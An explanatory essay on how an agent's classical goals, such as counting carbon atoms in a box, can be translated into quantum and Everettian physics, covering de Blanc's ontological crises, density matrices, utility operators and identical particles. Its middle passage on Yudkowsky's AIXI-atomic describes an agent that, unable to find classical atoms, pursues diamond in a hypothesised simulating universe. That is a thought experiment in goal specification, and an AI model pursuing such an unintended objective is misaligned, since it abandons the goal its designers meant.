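# Translating Classical Preferences into Quantum and Everettian Physics

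## What happens to a goal when physics drops the objects it is about?

Decision theory describes an agent by its beliefs about the world and its preferences among possible states of the world. Most preferences that people have written down refer to classical things, such as bodies that are in one place at a time, atoms that can be labeled and followed, and events that either happen or don't. Quantum theory, which replaced classical physics as the basic account of matter in the 1920s, has none of these among its basic ingredients. It describes a system by a quantum state, a mathematical object in which classical things appear only as approximations. Translating a classical preference means finding a rule that ranks quantum states and still deserves to count as the old preference. The problem belongs to decision theory and the philosophy of physics, but some of its best-known examples come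 from writers on artificial intelligence, because people who build a machine have to write down its goal.

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its model defines temperature by how atoms move, so its goal is ultimately about atoms. Its makers then replace the classical model with a quantum one. In the new model, atoms are neither clearly defined nor fundamental, and the model may not refer to them at all. The agent now predicts better but can no longer work out which outcomes it prefers.

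An agent is in what de Blanc calls an ontological crisis when its goal refers to things that its new model of the world does not contain. The agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model. Its utility function gives each possible state a number, higher for states the agent prefers. Under uncertainty, the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by the probability of each state. Adding the same constant to all the numbers, or multiplying them all by the same positive factor, does not change any of the agent's choices.

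People's goals usually survive changes in physics without much trouble. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, attributes this to human values not being defined at the low level, so they survive when knowledge of that level changes. Someone who wanted a warm room in 1920 still wanted one in 1930. De Blanc's agent is worse off because its goal is defined in terms of temperature, which is defined in terms of atoms, the level at which the physics changed.

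The difficulty is easier to see with two simpler agents. The carbon counter wants as many carbon atoms as possible in a certain box. A classical state is a list of particles, each with a kind, a position and a momentum, and the carbon counter's utility is the number of carbon atoms on the list that are inside the box. The atom keeper wants one particular carbon atom, say number 17 on the list, in a particular place. Its utility is 1 if the atom is there and 0 otherwise. If atom 17 is there and trades places with atom 18, also carbon, the carbon counter's utility stays the same but the atom keeper's falls to 0. The atom keeper's goal therefore depends on more of the classical ontology, because it requires a fact about which atom is which.

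### What a translation has to do

A translation is a rule that turns a utility function on classical states into one on quantum states. At the least, the new function should agree with the old one wherever the old description was adequate. If the box holds ten carbon atoms, each about as well localised as atoms in a solid can be, the translated function should give that quantum state a value of 10, or very near it. If it didn't, the translation would have changed the agent's goal.

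De Blanc asks for something close to this when he lists what a map between two models should satisfy. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that their states match one to one and the matching preserves all relations among them, the map should be that matching. If they are nearly isomorphic, the map should be nearly an isomorphism. He reasons that two good models of the same reality will resemble it, and therefore each other. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a stricter definition, for features of a situation instead of whole states. It defines a linear ontology translation as a linear function from the new model's features to the old model's features that gives exactly the old description in every case both models cover.

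The carbon counter cannot exactly match the classical count in every case. Quantum theory allows states that the classical model cannot describe, even wrongly, so those states have no classical count. A single carbon atom can illustrate such a state.

### One atom, inside and outside

Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, begins with a single carbon atom at energies so low that its internal structure doesn't matter. Classically, its position and momentum are all there is to know. In quantum theory its state is a vector, which one can write out as a complex number for every point of space. The carbon counter needs only a coarser distinction, between an atom inside the box, |in⟩, and an atom outside it, |out⟩. The general state is then

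|ψ⟩ = α|in⟩ + β|out⟩.

The complex numbers α and β are the amplitudes, and |α|² + |β|² = 1. When neither is zero, the state is a superposition, a sum of distinct states each multiplied by its amplitude. Someone who measures where the atom is gets one definite answer, which is "inside" with probability |α|² and "outside" with probability |β|² (the Born rule). Many textbooks add that the measurement collapses the state, replacing |ψ⟩ by |in⟩ or |out⟩ to match the answer.

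If a superposition only expressed ignorance, the atom would really be either inside or outside, and the amplitudes would only encode the odds. The carbon counter could then keep its old function and average over the two cases.

The trouble is interference. Suppose a device, a mixer, turns |in⟩ into (|in⟩ + |out⟩)/√2 and |out⟩ into (|in⟩ − |out⟩)/√2. An atom that enters in either state comes out inside half the time, so an atom that was in one of the two states, without our knowing which, would also come out inside half the time. But an atom that enters in the superposition (|in⟩ + |out⟩)/√2 comes out inside every time. Its two parts each contribute an amplitude of ½ to |in⟩, which add to 1, and they contribute ½ and −½ to |out⟩, which add to 0. Amplitudes add before they are squared to give probabilities, and unlike probabilities, they can cancel. Wallace gets the same result from a beam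 of carbon atoms fired at a barrier with two slits, where the pattern on the screen behind it is not the sum of the patterns that each slit produces alone.

An agent can also be ignorant of where the atom is, and the density matrix, usually written ρ, describes both superposition and ignorance. For the state above, ρ is a two-by-two matrix. Its diagonal entries, |α|² and |β|², are the probabilities of finding the atom inside and outside. Its off-diagonal entries, αβ* and α*β (the star marks the complex conjugate), are responsible for interference. If the atom is instead either inside or outside, with the same probabilities, and nobody knows which, the diagonal entries are unchanged and the off-diagonal entries are zero.

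Entanglement is the last ingredient. Let a detector record where the atom is. If it works properly on |in⟩ and on |out⟩, then the rule by which quantum states change over time fixes what it does to a superposition:

(α|in⟩ + β|out⟩) |ready⟩ → α|in, reads "in"⟩ + β|out, reads "out"⟩.

Atom and detector now share one state, and neither has a state vector of its own. Physicists can still calculate a density matrix for the atom alone, and its off-diagonal entries are zero. An experimenter who controls both atom and detector could in principle recover the interference, but measurements on the atom alone will not show it.

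| One carbon atom, equal amplitudes or odds | Diagonal of ρ | Off the diagonal | Inside after the mixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | always |
| Unknown, inside or outside | ½, ½ | 0, 0 | half the time |
| Superposition after the detector has recorded it | ½, ½ | 0, 0 | half the time |

The carbon counter's old rule gives an expected count of ½ for the atom of unknown position, but it gives no value for the superposition. A new rule that agrees with the old one must assign 1 to |in⟩ and 0 to |out⟩, and many rules do. The agent could value a superposition at |α|², at |α|⁴, or at 1 when |α|² is above ½ and 0 otherwise. An equal superposition is then worth ½, ¼ or 0, respectively. Any grounds for preferring one of these rules must come from something other than the values the old goal assigns to classical states.

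The recorded superposition is harder to classify. The atom's density matrix is the same as if the atom were in one of the two states and we didn't know which, yet the joint state of atom and detector still contains both parts. Whether the carbon counter may treat it as an ordinary gamble depends on what happened to the part it doesn't see, and interpretations of quantum theory disagree about that.

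### Everett's interpretation

The physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that there is no collapse. The quantum state always changes by the same deterministic law, and an observer is one more physical system under that law. When someone checks on the atom, they end up as the detector did, in a joint state with the atom, α|in, sees "in"⟩ + β|out, sees "out"⟩. Each part of this state contains a person who sees the atom in a definite place rather than a blurred atom, which is why, Wallace argues, the theory fits ordinary experience without any addition. Contact with the environment suppresses interference between the two parts (this is decoherence), so each evolves almost as if the other were absent. These parts are called branches, and a branch's weight is the squared size of its amplitude. On the Everett interpretation, also called the many-worlds interpretation, every branch is equally real,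 and the atom is inside the box in one and outside it in the other.

Physicists have not settled on this view or any other. In 2025 the journal *Nature* invited more than 15,000 researchers to a survey, and over 1,100 answered. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports that 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, a family of views on which unmeasured properties have no fixed values. Another 17% favoured views on which the theory concerns only knowledge, and 15% favoured many worlds. Only 24% of respondents thought their favourite was actually correct; the rest called it adequate, or useful in some circumstances. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) had 1,675 responses, with 35.7% for Copenhagen and 11% for many worlds, which came behind both "other" and "no opinion". Both surveys relied on people who chose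 to respond, so the exact shares mean little, but the disagreement is real.

Wallace argues that the head count is irrelevant because physicists in practice use a quantum theory without collapse, and because no known rival reproduces more than a fraction of its predictions. Blackshaw and Franklin (2026), in *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, are more reserved. They report that the modern version's treatment of worlds as stable patterns in the quantum state remains philosophically controversial, and that its account of probability is "strongly contested". If every outcome is certain to occur, it isn't obvious what |α|² would be the probability of.

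How much a classical goal loses depends partly on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is right. In David Bohm's theory, which 7% chose in the *Nature* survey, particles have definite positions at all times and a wave steers them. A goal about where atoms are would remain mostly intact under that theory. Wallace replies that Bohm's theory works for slow particles in the absence of electromagnetic radiation, and that nobody has satisfactorily extended it to quantum field theory, on which most quantum predictions rest. An agent could still bet that someone will find such an extension. Otherwise it has only the quantum state to work with.

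### Two agents with no translation

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes on decision theory, imagined a robot that finds and collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model consists of everyday objects that follow something like high-school physics, plus some rudimentary psychology for the people and pets, and its utility function takes these objects as input. A prankster then upgrades the model to modern particle physics. The utility function receives particles instead of objects with shapes and colours, throws an error and crashes the program that controls the robot. The carbon counter would fail in the same way if someone gave its counting rule a state vector.

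In *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the reference site Arbital, the AI theorist and Arbital contributor Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a failure that an agent's owner is less likely to notice than a crash. He starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which has more computing power than the world it lives in. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about what produces its sensory data and updates on the evidence by the rules of probability. Yudkowsky's variant, AIXI-atomic, considers only universes made of classical atoms, and its goal is diamond, measured as the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Because every hypothesis is a list of atoms, the agent can calculate this number for any future it considers. If its goal were carbon in a box, it would count the carbon atoms in the box instead.

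Yudkowsky then asks what AIXI-atomic would do in the actual universe. Quantum experiments produce data that no simple classical universe would produce, but the agent cannot conclude that the world is quantum, because its hypotheses are all classical. The simplest one left is that an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. AIXI-atomic comes to believe this and tries to maximise the diamond in the outer universe, where the computer is. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know what that would look like in our universe, but there is no reason to expect it to produce much diamond here.

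One might blame the agent's beliefs and hope to cure it by letting it believe in quantum physics. The cure fails if the utility function stays as it was. Compare two agents. The disbeliever gives all quantum universes probability zero. The indifferent agent gives them whatever probability the evidence supports, but since its utility function counts fundamental atoms and finds none there, it assigns every outcome in them the same number, k. Let C be the set of classical hypotheses, and let P(C) and P(Q) be the indifferent agent's probabilities that the universe is classical or quantum. Its expected utility for an action a is

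EU(a) = Σ P(h)·U(h, a) + k·P(Q),

where the sum runs over the hypotheses h in C. The last term is the same for every action, because nothing the agent does can change which kind of universe it lives in. So it has no effect on the choice. The disbeliever computes the same sum divided by P(C), a positive constant, and that has no effect either. New evidence raises or lowers the classical hypotheses relative to one another by the same factors for both agents, so they go on choosing alike for as long as P(C) is above zero.

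Suppose the indifferent agent is almost certain of quantum theory but assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to the giant classical computer. One action would fill its box with carbon in the quantum world and do nothing in the classical one. Another would do nothing in the quantum world and put ten fundamental carbon atoms in the box in the classical one. The agent takes the second action, because a one-in-a-billion chance of ten atoms has positive expected utility, while the first action adds no utility in either world. Its beliefs about physics are still excellent. Yudkowsky says that AIXI-atomic cares only about fundamental carbon, and the algebra supports him. Nobody could tell from its behaviour alone whether it has a false belief about physics or a utility function that values all quantum outcomes equally.

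A commenter on Arbital objected that the puzzle is an artefact of the toy example, because no sensible designer would write out a model of the world by hand and point to the diamonds in it. The commenter argued that whatever process first taught an agent a concept could teach it again under new physics. This seems right as advice to designers. It helps less with the question of what a goal about atoms means once there are no fundamental atoms, because the learning process would still settle on one answer among several, and someone may want to know whether it was the right one.

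Intuitively, an agent that counts carbon atoms should, on learning nuclear physics, conclude that a carbon atom was always a nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons, and keep counting. De Blanc had already proposed a candidate formula for producing this behaviour in general when Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had one. The formula pairs up the states of two models by how well each model can reproduce the other's predictions, but de Blanc called it ad hoc and defined it only for models with finitely many states.

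## Can matching the two theories' predictions produce the translation?

In the models that de Blanc's formula covers, the agent never observes the state directly. At each time step the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state with fixed probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The new state then produces an observation, also with fixed probabilities. A model therefore consists of a table of transition probabilities Tᵃ for each action a, and a table of observation probabilities A. Subscript 0 marks the old model's tables and subscript 1 the new model's. Both models have the same actions and observations, because changing the theory doesn't change the agent's motors or sensors.

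Only the old states have utilities, so the formula needs a function φ that leads from new states back to old ones. This function is stochastic, which means that for each new state j it gives a probability φ(i|j) to every old state i. The new utility is the old one averaged over these probabilities, or in mathematical terms U composed with φ:

U′(j) = Σᵢ φ(i|j)·U(i).

De Blanc chooses φ so that each model can simulate the other as well as possible. For this he also needs a function ψ from old states to new ones, which he writes as φ⁻¹ although it need not undo φ exactly. To predict what an action does in the new model, the agent can translate the present state with φ, look up the action in the old model's table, and translate the result back with ψ. So ψT₀ᵃφ should be close to T₁ᵃ, and in the other direction φT₁ᵃψ should be close to T₀ᵃ. Observations have to match as well, so A₀φ should be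 close to A₁, and A₁ψ close to A₀.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), measures how closely the probability distribution Q matches the distribution P. It is zero when the two are the same, and infinite when an outcome has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q. P is always a model's own table, and Q is the other model's imitation of it. The translation is the φ that, together with its ψ, minimizes the sum of all these divergences.

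In an online discussion of Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, one reader wondered why anyone should use this divergence in particular, since D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) are generally different. Another thought the search for a specific algorithm "doomed or at least highly premature", because the choice of ontology involves so many unsolved philosophical problems. Treating a model's own table as the truth and the imitation as an approximation gives a natural order, which partly answers the first objection, but it doesn't explain why this measure is better than others with the same property.

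### From four places to five

De Blanc tried the formula on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and a step into the end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Being at the right end has utility 1, and being anywhere else has utility 0. The agent then learns that the corridor has five places.

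A program started from random tables and improved them in small steps until no small step helped. Different starts led to different results, and the reported result is the best of ten runs. In that run, φ sends the two ends of the new corridor to the two ends of the old one, and the second and fourth places to the old second and third. It sends the middle place, which has no counterpart, to the old second place with probability 0.503 and to the old third place with probability 0.496. The new utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, which matches what most people would say without a formula.

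The two models match less closely than this result suggests. An agent that steps right from the middle of the new corridor is certain to reach the fourth place. With the reported φ and ψ, the old model gives this a probability of only 0.36, and it gives 0.50 to the right end. De Blanc remarks that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the initial information, but an agent in the middle place returns there with probability 0.28. Some loss is unavoidable when five places are mapped to four. The goal still carries over because it concerns a place that the agent can recognise by sight in both models.

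In 2013, Thomas Colthurst raised the more basic objection that U composed with φ may not be the utility the agent wants. Suppose the old world is a line of positions 0 to 9 and the agent wants to be as far along it as possible, so its utility is the position. It then discovers that there are a hundred positions, 0 to 99, and that each old position was a block of ten. If we compose the old utility with the obvious map from new positions to old ones, moving from 10 to 19 is worth nothing and moving from 19 to 20 is worth a whole unit. Surely the agent would rather each step were worth a tenth of a unit.

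One reply is that φ is stochastic, so U′ is an average over old states and can change smoothly as the probabilities change. In the corridor, for example, if the agent had valued the four old places at 1, 2, 3 and 4, the reported φ would give the five new places the values 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4. This answers the complaint about staircases only when the best φ happens to spread its probabilities in the right way, which the formula does not ensure because it selects φ for prediction alone. Colthurst's own remedy was to consider all utility functions whose average over each block equals the old value, and choose the one that best fits the agent's further preferences about its utility function. He suggested preferences for smoothness, symmetry and simplicity.

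### Old states from a density matrix

Now let the new model be quantum theory, so that φ takes a density matrix ρ and returns a probability for each old state. It seems hard to deny that φ should respect probabilistic mixtures. Suppose someone tosses a coin and prepares ρ₁ with probability p and ρ₂ otherwise. The density matrix for this procedure is pρ₁ + (1 − p)ρ₂, and *Functional Analysis* (2021) argues that the resulting probabilities should be the same mixture of the probabilities for ρ₁ and for ρ₂.

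This condition alone nearly determines the form of φ. *No Information Without Disturbance* (Busch 2007) gives the argument. A function that respects mixtures extends to a linear function on all matrices of the relevant kind. If its values also lie between 0 and 1, the probability of each old state i must be Tr(ρEᵢ) for some matrix Eᵢ, where the trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The Eᵢ must add up to the identity matrix, because the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists call such a set of matrices a generalised measurement or POVM (positive-operator-valued measure), but nobody has to perform it. *A Universal Formulation of Uncertainty Relation for Errors under Local Representability* (2022) points out that one can also read such a map as embedding a quantum system in a classical model, which is what a translation needs.

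The new utility follows in one line:

U′(ρ) = Σᵢ U(i)·Tr(ρEᵢ) = Tr(ρÛ), with Û = Σᵢ U(i)Eᵢ.

The matrix Û is the utility operator. The carbon counter's single atom is an easy case. The matrix for "inside" must give probability 1 for |in⟩ and 0 for |out⟩. The only matrix that does this and keeps every probability between 0 and 1 has a 1 in the diagonal entry for |in⟩ and zeros everywhere else. Since |in⟩ has utility 1 and |out⟩ has utility 0, this matrix is also Û, and a superposition α|in⟩ + β|out⟩ has utility |α|².

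The condition on mixtures rules out the rival rules, under which the superposition was worth |α|⁴, or 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. Suppose a fair coin toss selects either (|in⟩ + |out⟩)/√2 or (|in⟩ − |out⟩)/√2, and in a second procedure it selects either |in⟩ or |out⟩. The off-diagonal entries of the first pair cancel, so both procedures have the same density matrix. The |α|⁴ rule gives the first procedure an average value of ¼ and the second ½, so the value it assigns cannot be a function of the density matrix.

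This is a real argument, but it assumes much of what it seems to prove. Physicists assign the two procedures the same density matrix because the Born rule predicts the same statistics for both in every possible measurement. An agent that values only density matrices therefore already ignores any difference that doesn't affect Born-rule probabilities. The squared-amplitude weighting comes from using density matrices, and matching the predictions adds nothing to it. On Everett's interpretation, where both outcomes occur, the weighting needs a separate justification.

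Some decision theorists reach the same form from conditions on preferences. De Vos, De Cooman and colleagues (2025), in *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics*, treat a measurement Â as an act with an uncertain reward, and state postulates that fix the reward at ⟨Ψ|Â|Ψ⟩ when the state is |Ψ⟩. This equals Tr(ρÂ) when the agent knows the state vector. *Decoherence, Branching, and the Born Rule in a Mixed-State Everettian Multiverse* (2023) arrives at Tr(ρX̂) for bets on quantum outcomes, where X̂ lists the payoffs. It assumes that preferences are transitive and have numerical values, and that two separate payoffs are worth their sum.

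*An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (Duarte, 2026) drops the assumption that an agent can compare every pair of options. An act f assigns each ordinary state of the world s a matrix f(s) of the same kind as the Eᵢ above. The agent prefers one act to another when the first act's value of Σ p(s)·Tr(ρf(s)) is at least as large as the second's for every pair (p, ρ) in a certain set, where p is a probability distribution over the states of the world. The derivation assumes from the start that the matrices are sources of physical probability, and to get this form it needs conditions that have no counterpart in the classical theorem it extends. So the trace form has considerable support, but that support depends on premises about rational preference and probability that the carbon counter's old goal did not contain.

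### One particle, two paths

De Blanc's criterion still has to choose among the many sets of matrices Eᵢ. The smallest test case is an interferometer, a device that splits a particle's path in two and then rejoins them. If the carbon counter's box surrounds the upper path, the old model has two states, "upper" and "lower". A 50:50 beam splitter does the same as the mixer described earlier. The old model can reproduce the results of a detector placed right after the beam splitter by using a table that sends both states to (½, ½).

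If a second, identical beam splitter follows the first with no detector between them, the old table gives ½·½ + ½·½ = ½ for the upper path, as it would for any incoming distribution. The quantum particle instead always returns to the path it started on, because the parts of its state interfere as they did in the mixer. *Quantitative Robustness Analysis of Quantum Programs (Extended Version)* (2018) models the experiment with photons in this way and contrasts it with the classical expectation that half the photons reach each detector. Deutsch, Ekert and Lupacchini (1999), in *Machines, Logic and Quantum Physics*, describe two half-silvered mirrors after which the photon always leaves on the opposite path. The outcomes differ because the mirrors add different phases. In both versions, two devices that each behave like a random switch produce a fixed result when one follows the other, which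 no process with two classical states and no memory can do.

The failure comes in degrees. Suppose that something between the beam splitters partly records the path, so that the off-diagonal entries of ρ shrink to a fraction c of their size. (How contact with the environment does this is a separate matter.) After the first beam splitter ρ has ½ in both diagonal places and c/2 in the others, and after the second the particle is back on its original path with probability

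½ + c/2 = (1 + c)/2.

The old model still predicts ½. The divergence between the two predictions is 1 bit when c = 1, 0.19 bits when c = ½ and 0.007 bits when c = 0.1. For small c, it shrinks with the square of c. The old model therefore fits only in the limit where c goes to 0, and there the path works as an old state.

A map φ from quantum states to two old states that isn't based on the path might let the old model simulate the beam splitter exactly. One can check every possibility. Three numbers, x, y and z, determine the density matrix of a two-path particle. The number z is the probability of the upper path minus that of the lower path, while x and y are, up to sign, twice the real and imaginary parts of the off-diagonal entry. The beam splitter swaps x with z and reverses the sign of y. Any φ that respects mixtures gives the first old state a probability p equal to a constant plus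 some multiple of each of x, y and z. The old model can simulate a device exactly only if p after the device depends only on p before it.

| φ gives the first old state the probability p = | After the beam splitter | After a phase shift of one eighth of a turn |
|---|---|---|
| ½(1 + z), the path | ½(1 + x), which p doesn't determine | p |
| ½(1 + y) | 1 − p | p doesn't determine it |
| ½(1 + (x + z)/√2) | p | p doesn't determine it |
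| a constant | p | p |

The second and third maps fit the beam splitter perfectly. Under the second, the beam splitter swaps the old model's two states, and under the third it leaves them unchanged. But neither map measures the path. The second gives ½ whether the particle is on the upper or the lower path. The third gives 0.85 for the upper path and 0.15 for the lower, but it mixes the path with x, so the agent could not recover from it what a detector on the path would show. An agent using either translation would pursue a goal about something other than the path.

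A thin glass plate placed in one path shifts the phase there by an eighth of a turn. This leaves z unchanged, but replaces x by (x − y)/√2 and y by (x + y)/√2. No combination of x and y becomes a multiple of itself under this shift, so p can contain neither and must be a constant plus a multiple of z. The beam splitter turns z into x, so that multiple must be zero. Only the constant map can therefore simulate both devices exactly. Busch calls such an observable trivial because its statistics carry no information about the state.

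A constant φ gives every quantum state the same utility, so requiring the old model to track the new one perfectly turns the carbon counter into the indifferent agent described earlier. De Blanc's criterion would not automatically select this map, because it also counts observations, and a constant map cannot reproduce what a path detector shows. The best φ would be a compromise between predicting motion and predicting observations. Where the compromise falls depends on how much weight each of the infinitely many quantum states gets in the sum. De Blanc lists continuous models among the cases still to deal with.

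### A larger old model

The physicist Lucien Hardy proved that no finite number of classical states, however large, is enough to match the quantum predictions, even for a single two-path particle. His proof, explained in *Are quantum states real?* (2012), depends on the infinite number of different superpositions α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. *Is the quantum state real?* (2014), a review of such theorems, reports Montina's result that the number of parameters describing a classical state must grow exponentially with the number of quantum systems.

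Models with infinitely many states can work. *Local model of a qubit in the interferometric setup* (2015) reproduces the two-path circuits with a classical random process in which the real particle takes one path and a "ghost" with its own phase may take the other. An agent that believed this model could count the real particles and ignore the ghosts, much as it could keep most of its old goal under Bohm's theory. But it would have to believe that the ghosts exist, and the model covers only one particle on two paths.

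Ferrie, Morris and Emerson (2009), in *Necessity of negativity in quantum theory*, prove a more general limit. They consider pairs of maps, one from quantum states to probability distributions over classical states and the other from quantum measurements to classical ones. If both maps respect mixtures and together give the right statistics, some of the "probabilities" must be negative or greater than 1. This is because any two classical measurements can in principle be carried out together, but some pairs of quantum measurements cannot. Ferrie et al. note that dropping the condition on mixtures would lead to another kind of classical model, called contextual.

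There is no such obstacle for the states alone. Ferrie and colleagues cite an earlier result that a suitable φ into finitely many old states reproduces every expected value exactly, if we can freely choose the numbers attached to those states. Four old states are enough for a two-path particle. One such φ gives the first old state probability ¼(1 + z) and divides the rest among the other three in a way that depends on x, y and z. If the first old state has utility 2 and the others 0, the average is ½(1 + z), which is the probability of the upper path and so the right value for the carbon counter. But for an atom that is certainly in the box, this φ gives a fifty-fifty chance of "two atoms" and "none". The expected utility is right even though the old states no longer describe the situation, so matching expected utilities is a weaker requirement than matching states.

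### What agreement on definite states leaves open

Suppose φ sends each definite quantum state to its old counterpart with certainty, for example |in⟩ to "inside" and |out⟩ to "outside". Then the one-atom argument above fixes every Eᵢ, and all the off-diagonal entries of Û are zero. If the agent instead requires only that Û give each definite state its old utility, this fixes the diagonal of Û but not the off-diagonal entries.

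For the atom inside or outside the box, Û has 1 and 0 on the diagonal, and some number w and its complex conjugate w* off it. The values that Û gives to quantum states then range from ½ − √(¼ + |w|²) to ½ + √(¼ + |w|²). If w is 0.1, some superposition is worth about 1.01, which is more than an atom certainly inside, and another is worth less than an atom certainly outside. All values stay between 0 and 1 only if w is zero. There is good reason for that limit, since under the old goal nothing was better for one atom than being inside.

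The limit is much less strict when two states have the same intermediate utility. Suppose the box has room for two atoms and the utility is half the number inside, so that it still runs from 0 to 1. A single atom may be in the left half or the right half, and both states have utility ½. On these two states Û has ½ on the diagonal and w off it, so its values range from ½ − |w| to ½ + |w|, and w can be anything up to ½ in size. If w = ½, Û still matches the old goal on every definite state and stays within the old range. But it gives the superposition (|left⟩ + |right⟩)/√2 a utility of 1, the same as two atoms, and (|left⟩ − |right⟩)/√2 a utility of 0, the same as an empty box, although both superpositions contain exactly one atom.

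*Projective Expected Utility* (La Mura 2008) treats such terms as preferences. It represents an ordinary lottery by a vector whose entries are the square roots of the probabilities, and calculates the lottery's value with a matrix like Û. An off-diagonal entry is the amount by which the value of an equal chance of two outcomes differs from the average of their utilities. La Mura wants to explain choices that violate expected utility theory. For example, most people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. The chances of winning in the second pair are four times those in the first, so expected utility theory cannot fit both choices. La Mura gives the prizes utilities of 13 and 10, gives winning nothing 0, and sets the off-diagonal entries between winning nothing and each prize to −1. The first two lotteries are then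 worth 1.8 and 1.63, and the second two 10 and 9.6, as the choices require. The matrix describes a coherent attitude to risk, but the carbon counter has no reason to share it.

Symmetry, one of the further preferences Colthurst lists, gives a better ground for deciding the carbon counter's case. Shifting the phase on the right half of the box multiplies w by a complex number of size 1. If the agent doesn't care about the phase between "left" and "right", Û must stay the same under every such shift, which requires w = 0. This indifference is a natural reading of a goal that counts atoms, but the old goal doesn't imply it, because classical states have no phases.

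An agent that found even this too bold could leave w undetermined, and prefer one quantum state to another only when it has higher expected utility under every permitted Û. Duarte's family of pairs (p, ρ) does this for beliefs, and the same approach would work for utilities. The agent would then be unable to rank some superpositions of "left" and "right" against others, though it could always rank definite states. It would be less undecided when there is less coherence, because w enters Tr(ρÛ) only multiplied by the off-diagonal entries of ρ, and when those are zero every permitted Û gives the same value.

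## What becomes of a carbon atom, and of one particular carbon atom?

A classical state gives each particle a number, and the atom keeper's goal refers to one of those numbers. Physicists also number the particles in a quantum state, but for particles of the same kind they use only states in which it makes no difference which particle has which number.

Two carbon-12 atoms, both in their lowest energy state, are in separate boxes. In the state |LR⟩, atom 1 is in the left box and atom 2 is in the right one, and in |RL⟩ they are swapped. If exchanging two such atoms never produces a physically different state, an exchange can only multiply the state vector by a complex number c of size 1, because two vectors represent the same state only if they differ by such a factor. Exchanging the atoms twice restores the original vector, so c² = 1, and c is either 1 or −1. Particles are bosons if their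 joint states are symmetric (c = 1) and fermions if their joint states are antisymmetric (c = −1).

Protons, neutrons and electrons are fermions. A carbon-12 atom contains six of each, so exchanging two of these atoms exchanges eighteen pairs of fermions, and (−1)¹⁸ = 1. Carbon-12 atoms are therefore bosons. Two of them can be in the state (|LR⟩ + |RL⟩)/√2 but not in |LR⟩ alone.

This argument depends mostly on the supposition that an exchange makes no physical difference. Goyal (2026), in *Identical Quantum Particles as Potential Parts*, treats the restriction to symmetric and antisymmetric states as a postulate, which Dirac and Heisenberg introduced in 1926. He points out that physicists can state and apply the postulate without claiming that identical particles are indistinguishable, and that they use "indistinguishable" in at least six different senses. The evidence for the postulate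 is that models built with it make correct predictions.

The usual illustration, also found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory* (2000), puts two particles in two boxes. Classically there are four arrangements: both left, both right, and two with one in each box. If all four are equally likely, the probability of one in each box is ½. Two bosons have three states, |LL⟩, |RR⟩ and (|LR⟩ + |RL⟩)/√2, and if these are equally likely the probability is ⅓. Two fermions have only (|LR⟩ − |RL⟩)/√2, so there is always one in each box.

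Interference can reveal whether two atoms differ in some way that nobody has noticed. An online essay, *Can You Prove Two Particles Are Identical?*, asks how an experiment could rule out such a difference, since any instrument might stop one decimal place short of it. The mixer turns |in⟩ and |out⟩ into equal superpositions that differ only by a minus sign. Suppose two atoms enter it, one from inside the box and one from outside. They can end up one on each side in two ways, with amplitudes ½ and −½. If anything at all distinguishes the atoms, these are two different outcomes with probability ¼ each. If nothing does, they are the same outcome, and for bosons the amplitudes cancel.

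| One atom enters the mixer from each side | Both inside | One on each side | Both outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms that differ in some way | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |
| Identical bosons (carbon-12) | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Identical fermions (carbon-13, spins aligned) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Physicists have seen the boson pattern with photons and with helium atoms. Any mark that fully distinguished the atoms would bring back the ½ in the middle column, however hard the mark was to read.

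Let P be any exchange of identical atoms. Every allowed density matrix satisfies PρP⁻¹ = ρ, so Tr(ρÛ) = Tr(ρP⁻¹ÛP). The utility operator Û therefore gives the same expected utilities as any version of Û with the atoms renumbered, and the same as the average of all the renumbered versions. This average equals Û if the old utility function never depended on how the atoms were numbered. Otherwise, averaging removes the dependence, so only goals that don't depend on the numbering can come through unchanged.

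Averaging doesn't change the carbon counter's values, because renumbering the atoms doesn't change how many are in the box. Suppose the atom keeper's world contains N carbon atoms of the same isotope. After averaging, the value the atom keeper put on having atom 17 in the chosen place becomes the mean number of these atoms in that place, divided by N. Multiplying by N doesn't change its choices, so the atom keeper now behaves like a carbon counter with a very small box.

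Goyal gives a similar example with two positrons in separate traps. In the symmetrised state, the average position of "positron 1" is a point midway between the traps. Most physicists exclude such quantities from the theory. Hermann Weyl, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote in 1931 that one cannot "demand an alibi of an electron".

### Following an atom by where it is

The atom keeper might reply that it cared about a certain atom, say the one at a particular corner of a crystal at noon, and not about the number 17. In classical mechanics these two readings always refer to the same atom, because each atom has one continuous path.

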